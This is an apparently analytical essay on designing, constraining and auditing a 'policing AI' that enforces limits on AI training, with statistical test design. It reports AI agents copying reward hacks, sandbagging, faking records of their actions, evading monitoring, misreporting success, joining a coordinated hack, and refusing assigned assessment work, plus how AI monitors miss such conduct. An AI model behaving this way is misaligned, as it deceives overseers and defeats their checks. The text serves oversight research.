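A policing AI acts too often for a judge to approve every action, and people who approve routine requests soon approve nearly all of them. It makes sense to save individual approval for formal warnings and anything harsher, as the ladder of measures does. Questions and inspections could run under rules that an outside body approves each year. That body needs its own record of what the AI did, for example from the chips and networks the AI acted on, so that the AI can't decide which of its acts are recorded.

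### Closed lists, caps and sealed inspections

A closed list of purposes and measures doesn't stop a mandate from growing. Singapore's government first ruled out police use, then allowed it for a list of serious crimes, and the topics under Section 702 went from three to four. But a new entry on a list is easy to notice, which addresses Koops's worry that function creep can go unnoticed.

Acts that fall outside the list's wording are harder to notice, like the searches that the FBI didn't call searches. A mandate should therefore define each measure by its effect on the target. If "suspend" means any act that stops a run for more than a minute, the AI can't avoid the rules on suspension by slowing the chips to one calculation an hour and calling it a slowdown.

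Caps on resources have less of a track record. Section 702 sets conditions for each target but doesn't limit the number of targets. A fixed inventory of chips, money and keys would limit how large a policing AI could become, but it wouldn't stop the AI from using them for a new purpose. A cap can also become a quota. If the AI may carry out 100 inspections a year and violations become rare, its operators may use the remaining inspections on weaker suspicions to show that they need the budget. Each inspection should therefore also have to meet a fixed standard of evidence, and unused inspections should lapse without reducing the next year's allowance.

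The most direct defence against reuse is never to collect the extra data. In October 2026 a grand jury in a criminal case demanded information from Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Signal handed over the account's creation time and the date it last connected, because it had nothing else. If Signal had stored the messages and promised not to share them, it could have kept that promise only as far as the law allowed.

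Researchers call a more general version of this idea structured transparency. It means designing an inspection so that the inspector learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing more. For a training run, it might work like this:

1. The developer seals its logs by publishing a short code computed from them. Any later change to the logs would produce a different code.
2. The developer and the inspectorate agree on a program that asks one question, such as whether the run stayed below 10²⁴ operations.
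3. The program runs on a computer that neither side can secretly alter, and checks the logs against the published code.
4. It reports yes or no, and the computer erases its copy.

The inspectorate can't later search the logs for tax evasion because it never had them. But the method only proves something about the logs it receives, so the inspectorate still needs chip records or power readings to show that those logs are genuine. The method also works best for precise questions. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a run exceeded the limit, but judging whether a model could become dangerous might require an AI with wide access.

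Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so an inspector who may ask anything can reconstruct a secret one answer at a time. The mandate therefore has to limit the number of questions and fix their subjects. Forethought treats structured transparency as a possible way to build a nightwatchman that could enforce only its narrow code. Forethought also thinks no government should have such power at present, because tools for catching terrorists can also find political dissidents.

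### Appeal and compensation

People can contest a wider use of a power only if they know about it. The American surveillance court hears applications from the government alone, and a target usually never learns of the order. Companies that receive an order can challenge it, but the messages being collected are not their own. The family in Poole could complain to a tribunal because they found out that the council had followed them.

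Some AI monitors already make decisions that are hard to appeal. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches agents built on the company's models and can stop their conversations. The document warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity, yet there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. It tells developers not to retry automatically and to have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

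Ending a conversation is usually tolerable because the user can start another, but a developer can't so easily start another $50 million training run. A policing AI should have to notify the target of every measure, within a fixed period afterwards if the measure was secret, and an independent panel should be able to reverse it. The panel should publish how many appeals succeed under each clause of the mandate. If developers start winning far more appeals about one kind of suspension, the AI has probably begun to read the clause that permits it too broadly.

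Having to compensate developers for wrongful suspensions may lead an operator to ask why it keeps paying, even though the AI itself loses nothing. The appointing body should pay from a separate fund. Taking the money from the AI's inspection budget might make the AI more careful, but it would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes. For the same reason, the AI should have no part in deciding claims.

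### Separate systems to decide, check and act

The night watchman proposal divides the work among three systems, which seems a natural response to OpenAI's cases, in which one agent interpreted an instruction, approved its own interpretation and acted on it. But if the systems see each other's work, they may pick up each other's bad behavior.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could honestly fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

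In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule hadn't changed. Many of the agents wrote that the earlier acceptance showed the approach was allowed.

Another experiment used a setup close to the proposed division between deciding and checking. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the reviewer had nearly always marked it as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test.

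Reversing a wrong acceptance helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before an acceptance than after it. With a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

For a policing AI, the equivalent of a cheat would be a measure that exceeds its mandate, such as suspending a run on a single weak flag. If the checker approves one by mistake and a thousand copies of the deciding system can read the log, they may treat it as a precedent. The equivalent of the wrong test is an order to catch every prohibited project when the available evidence can't identify them all, because an honest system can't meet that target.

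This comparison has limits. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a designer can't judge whether a model is trustworthy by its brand alone.

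Separate roles are still worth having, because the reviewer stopped nearly every cheat from being accepted. The results suggest that the deciding systems should start each case afresh, without browsing a shared log of past measures. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The checker's refusals could go to human inspectors, who can look for patterns without copying them.

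Hiding the log makes it harder to give developers in similar positions the similar treatment they expect. People could periodically review past cases and turn the sound decisions into written guidance. That would be slower than letting the systems learn from each other, and the slowness is partly intentional.

### Who may change the mandate

All these safeguards depend on rules that somebody can change, which creates the dilemma that Forethought raised about its own code. If the rules are easy to change, a frightened or ambitious government can widen the mandate after the next accident, but if they are nearly impossible to change, nobody can correct a mistaken limit.

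A partial answer is to make the mandate easier to narrow than to widen. The figures below are an illustration.

| Change | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a power, or require more evidence for it | A simple majority of the appointing body, with 30 days' notice | Until someone changes it |
| Watch for a new route to a harm already on the list | An independent panel, which confirms that the harm is on the list | One year, renewable |
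| Add a harm or a measure | Two thirds of the appointing body, in a vote on nothing else | Two years, renewable by the same vote |
| Add a measure in an emergency | The head of the appointing body | 30 days, not renewable |

The separate vote is required because legislators would find it hard to reject the American defence bill over one clause on surveillance. The panel's role matters because a broad reading of a listed harm can add a new harm without a vote. For example, somebody will probably argue that cheap chips are a new route to superintelligence, or that a critical newspaper article is a new route to sabotage.

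Narrowing the mandate isn't always safe. A country secretly preparing its own superintelligence would gladly vote to remove the power to inspect without notice. The 30 days would give others time to respond, but they might not be able to stop the change if the country could gather a majority. A drafter could require a two-thirds vote to remove the few powers that detect hidden projects, though this would also make those powers harder to correct.

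Some corrections have to widen the mandate. If algorithms keep improving, a run of 10²³ operations may one day be as dangerous as one of 10²⁴ is now. To avoid repeated votes, the appointing body could agree in advance on a formula for lowering the limit, such as dividing it by three each year to match the estimated fall in the computation needed for an equally dangerous run.

If progress slowed and nobody changed the formula, the limit would still fall to 1/81 of its starting level after four years, and the policing AI would be stopping runs that threatened no one. The formula should have a floor that only a vote can lower. The AI could report the measurements that go into the formula if someone else checked them, but it should not propose or campaign for amendments, because nearly every extra power would make its task easier.

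## Testing whether the constraint holds

A mandate restrains a policing AI only if the AI follows it. An auditor can check this by giving the AI cases to decide. No standard test exists, so the one below is an illustration. It uses the ladder of measures, from observing a target to destroying its hardware.

### Cases with an agreed answer

Each case is a short simulation. The policing AI receives readings, documents and messages, chooses a measure, and then sees how a scripted developer responds. Before the test, a panel of experts agrees on the lightest measure that would be enough at each stage, given what the AI could know by then.

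The most useful cases differ from each other in a single fact. Most of these start with the developer who declared a 20-day run:

| Facts | Lightest sufficient measure |
|---|---|
| Power use matches the declared job | Observe |
| Power use is twice the declared rate on day 10 | Ask |
| The same reading, but this developer once moved its chips overnight after a question | Inspect without notice |
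| The same reading on day 19, too late for a full check at that speed | Slow |
| The model is copying itself to other computers | Suspend |
| An inspection has cleared a suspended run | Release |

The last row is easy to forget. If danger only rises in the test cases, the auditor will not find out whether the AI returns to less restrictive measures when danger falls.

The auditor keeps separate scores for doing too little, doing too much and skipping rungs. The first two scores compare the harshest measure the AI used with the harshest one the case required. The third depends on the order of the steps. For example, the AI might slow the chips on day 10 without first questioning or warning the developer. In the script, the developer would have ignored both a question and a warning, so slowing the chips would have become necessary by day 18. The AI picked the right measure, but it could not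 have known that on day 10, so it skipped rungs. The answer key also has to list the cases where skipping is allowed, such as when a model is copying itself.

A single accuracy figure would not distinguish responses that are too harsh from those that are too mild. A system that is too harsh in 10% of cases and one that is too mild in 10% would both score 90%, though the first burdens innocent developers and the second lets prohibited runs finish. The auditor should also record how many days of lawful work developers lose to each error, because an unnecessary question does much less harm than an unnecessary suspension.

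It also helps to score very crude rules, such as "always ask first" or "suspend every flagged run". If a crude rule scores as well as the policing AI, as one nearly did against Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, the test cases are too easy.

### Who sets the answer key

A panel should write the answer key, not the policing AI's builder, its targets or their competitors. The body that appoints the AI already sets the level of protection, so it could also choose the panel. The panel might have seven members, including inspectors, engineers, lawyers and someone nominated by the developers. Each member answers every case alone and writes down a reason before seeing the other answers, so that one confident person can't sway the rest.

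The auditor should keep all seven experts' answers. Suppose four would ask the developer a question, two would inspect and one would issue a warning. If the answer key lists only "ask", an AI that inspects is marked wrong, although two of the seven experts would have done the same. A fairer rule is to count a case towards the main scores only if at least six experts agree. In the other cases, any measure with two or more votes is acceptable, but the auditor reports how often the AI chose the harshest acceptable one. An AI that did so 80% of the time would be leaning towards severity, even though none of those choices counted as errors.

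Disputed cases should also go back to the appointing body, because when experts read the same clause differently, the wording is often at fault. Definitions made a large difference in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions. Earlier estimates came to about 50%, using looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of cheating.

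Experts make mistakes too, and even a few wrong labels can ruin a test for rare errors. The closest thing to a suitable labeled set is MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, which METR (2025) released to test AI monitors. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 of them innocent. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are also innocent, but expects about 6% of those labels (roughly 490) to be wrong. A perfect auditor would flag those 490 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%, so nobody could use such a set to show that a system's error rate is below 0.1%.

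People therefore have to review every innocent case in the main test. Having seven experts each spend ten minutes on each of 3,000 cases would take 3,500 hours. Two reviewers could settle the plain cases and send the seven experts only those on which they disagree.

### How many cases

Suppose the appointing body wants evidence that the AI wrongly suspends fewer than 0.1% of innocent runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n innocent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% must have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

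(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the rate. The number of cases grows if the auditor allows for errors:

| What the auditor wants to show, at 95% confidence | Errors seen | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions below 0.1% | 0 | About 3,000 innocent cases |
| Wrongful suspensions below 0.1% | 1 | About 4,700 innocent cases |
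| Wrongful suspensions below 0.1% | 2 | About 6,300 innocent cases |
| Missed violations below 1% | 0 | About 300 prohibited cases |
| Missed violations below 0.1% | 0 | About 3,000 prohibited cases |

The auditor has to choose a row before the test starts. Otherwise, an auditor who finds one error in 3,000 cases may be tempted to continue to 4,700 in the hope of finding no more. If auditors did this, a system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

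The smallest test, which allows no errors in 3,000 cases, also fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The same system would pass a test of about 17,000 cases with up to ten errors allowed about three times in four. The choice of test depends partly on budget, since somebody has to write and review the extra cases.

Simulated cases are the only practical way to measure misses this rare. If developers start five prohibited runs a year, it would take 600 years to collect 3,000 real cases.

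These figures assume that errors in different cases are unrelated, and they usually won't be. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and produce 30 versions of each by changing names and numbers. A system that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand several. A standard correction is:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ (rho) is how strongly errors within a scenario are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the 3,000 cases count as only about 770 independent cases, and a perfect score shows only that the rate is below 0.4%. MALT has a similar structure, since its 10,919 transcripts come from 403 tasks.

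Even a wrongful suspension rate of 0.1% may be too high, because a system that judged 10,000 lawful runs a year would suspend about ten of them. In the earlier example of rare prohibited runs, inspecting flagged runs before suspending any led to two wrongful suspensions a year. To show a rate that low, an auditor would need about 15,000 innocent cases.

### Repeating the test as violations become rare

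A system can pass the test once and still become harsher later. Levari and colleagues found that people widen their idea of a violation when violations become rare, so the auditor should repeat the test when violations are rare.

Each round could have 1,000 cases. Half are borderline but innocent, and the auditor reuses them in every round, changing names and other details so that the AI can't recognise them. Among the other 500, the number of prohibited cases falls from 400 in the first round to 200, then 60, then 10, and plainly innocent cases take their place. A second copy of the AI judges the same borderline cases while the number of prohibited cases stays at 400. If the first copy becomes harsher on the borderline cases and the second doesn't, the likely cause is that violations became rarer. With 500 borderline cases, the auditor has about an 85% chance of detecting a rise in overly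 harsh decisions from 5% to 10%.

The auditor must test the whole system as it would run in practice. If it keeps a log of past decisions, has an inspection quota or retrains on the AI's own flags, those features should stay active between rounds.

The AI could also start to miss violations, as people did in the simulated baggage search. Ten prohibited cases in the last round are too few to show this. The auditor would have to repeat that round about 30 times with new cases to collect 300.

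### How well AI systems judge other AI systems

People can't read everything a policing AI does in use, so other AIs will probably do much of the checking. In METR's tests on the reviewed MALT transcripts, the best AI monitors scored 0.96 for detecting reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. These scores are the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen transcript with the misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. With false positives fixed at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour. Access to the agent's written reasoning was very important for detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no trace in the finished work, but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code.

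Hall and Thompson repeated these tests in October 2026 with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the instructions close to the original so that the results would be comparable. All the auditors caught an agent that had rewritten its grading function so that every answer would pass. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and the study produced three false alarms for every two real catches.

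Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have gotten the models to do it. A policing AI that refused to look at evidence of misconduct would do too little, so an auditor should count refusals as errors instead of leaving them out of the results.

The sandbagging results probably overstate the auditors' ability to detect sandbagging. METR looked for natural examples and found none, apart from some agents that gave up early. So it instructed a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to do badly on purpose, and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from its reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. A test of a policing AI would have the same weakness if all the prohibited projects in it were easy to spot.

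However, AI checkers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of errors AI models could find in policy research papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. Errors in a paper are different from misconduct that an agent is trying to hide, but a test result for AI auditors could still go out of date within months. The appointing body should repeat the test whenever the policing AI or its auditor changes.

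Training can also teach an auditor to make unsupported claims. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to investigate models with hidden behaviours. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings were, or on finding the hidden behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Even then, the training had to include innocent models to keep false positives low, and in the best version those models made up half of the training. A policing AI rewarded only for catching violations would probably learn to make unsupported accusations too.

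False-positive rates are much lower in some deployed systems than in these studies. Anthropic's check on its coding agent wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, whereas researchers tested the auditors at a 5% false-positive rate. The check also caught a smaller share of real oversteps than the best auditors caught of reward hacking, although the tasks differ too much to compare directly. The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. If an agent takes 100 checked actions in a session and the errors are independent, a 0.4% rate means about a third of harmless sessions will have at least one wrongful block.

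None of these rates would be low enough for an AI to suspend runs on its own judgement under a 0.1% limit. At a 5% false-positive rate, an auditor would wrongly flag about 150 of the 3,000 innocent cases, though it could still choose which cases a person should look at first.

### An investigation that depended on AI analysts

The Hugging Face investigation shows what can go wrong outside a prepared test. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. To read the evidence, the researchers used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

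The analysts made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts were also too charitable. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent description, one analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, reviewing the same episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning.

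The analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, might also have been lying. The same model was behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and reading their transcripts might have made it more inclined to help them. The researchers saw no specific case of lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one. An auditor of a policing AI should therefore use at least one model from a different developer and compare the answers.

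About 7% of the transcripts used as evidence contained faked records of what an agent had done. Most of the fakes were small, obvious tests of the technique. An AI search found 96 transcripts with faked records but missed some faking by the agent that had set up the message board.

The researchers think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. At first, classifiers meant to prevent the model's misuse for hacking also hindered their investigation, until OpenAI let them use the model without those checks. Anyone who relies on AI to investigate a policing AI should arrange such access beforehand.

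The investigators checked whether their transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the action that had produced it. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor could easily copy this check by picking 100 interruptions at random from developers' own records and seeing whether each one appears in the policing AI's log.

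### What field records can add

All such tests are limited because a model that suspects it is being evaluated may act more mildly than it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Records of real work are a useful supplement to tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of misrepresenting success also appeared in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

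AI auditors can estimate rates like these without being right about every case, as long as someone knows their error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor flags 8% of a policing AI's decisions as too harsh, and is known to catch 80% of the harsh decisions and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The true share of harsh decisions is then about 4%. But when harsh decisions are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If that rate were really 6%, the true share would be 2.7%.

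The policing AI's own log of measures it considered and rejected is harder to interpret. A reviewer can see whether the AI overlooked an obvious milder option, but not whether a milder option would have worked, because the AI never tried it. One solution is to pick one in twenty cases at random and have the AI try the milder measure it was about to reject. This is reasonable only where there is time to use a stronger measure if the milder one fails. If the AI predicted that 10% of developers would answer a question and 70% do in these trials, it is too pessimistic about mild measures.

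The reasons in the log may not be the real ones either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which an AI model tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A policing AI could likewise reject an inspection and log a tidy reason that had little to do with its choice. Its behaviour when the facts change is better evidence of whether the constraint holds than its explanations are.

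When an appeal succeeds, people have re-examined the facts and found the suspension wrong, but this check covers only developers who chose to appeal. Suppose the AI suspends 100 runs, 20 developers appeal and 10 win. At least 10% of the suspensions were wrong, but nobody knows how many of the 80 unchallenged ones were. A small developer may not have appealed because an appeal would cost more than losing a week. The appeal panel should therefore also review a random sample of the unchallenged suspensions. If there are many to draw from and the panel finds no errors in a sample of about 60, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them were wrong.

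A chart of how severe a policing AI's measures are over time can show drift that no single case reveals. Similarly, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents into four levels of harm, from negligible to severe, and tracks each level's share by month. The figures are only a rough guide because users chose what to report and an AI assigned the labels. A policing AI's records could be more complete, because they would include every measure it took.

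The AI's measures may become harsher because the AI has drifted or because the developers are behaving worse. To find out which, the auditor can mix old and new cases, remove the dates, and ask the expert panel which measure each case needed. If the experts would have chosen milder measures than the AI did in the new cases but not in the old ones, the AI has drifted.

These records are useful only if the policing AI can't alter them. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, show in an economic model that rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the auditor will pick. But they find that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking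 because they expected a check on how they had got them. OpenAI's grader made no such check. An auditor should therefore choose the cases at random after they close.
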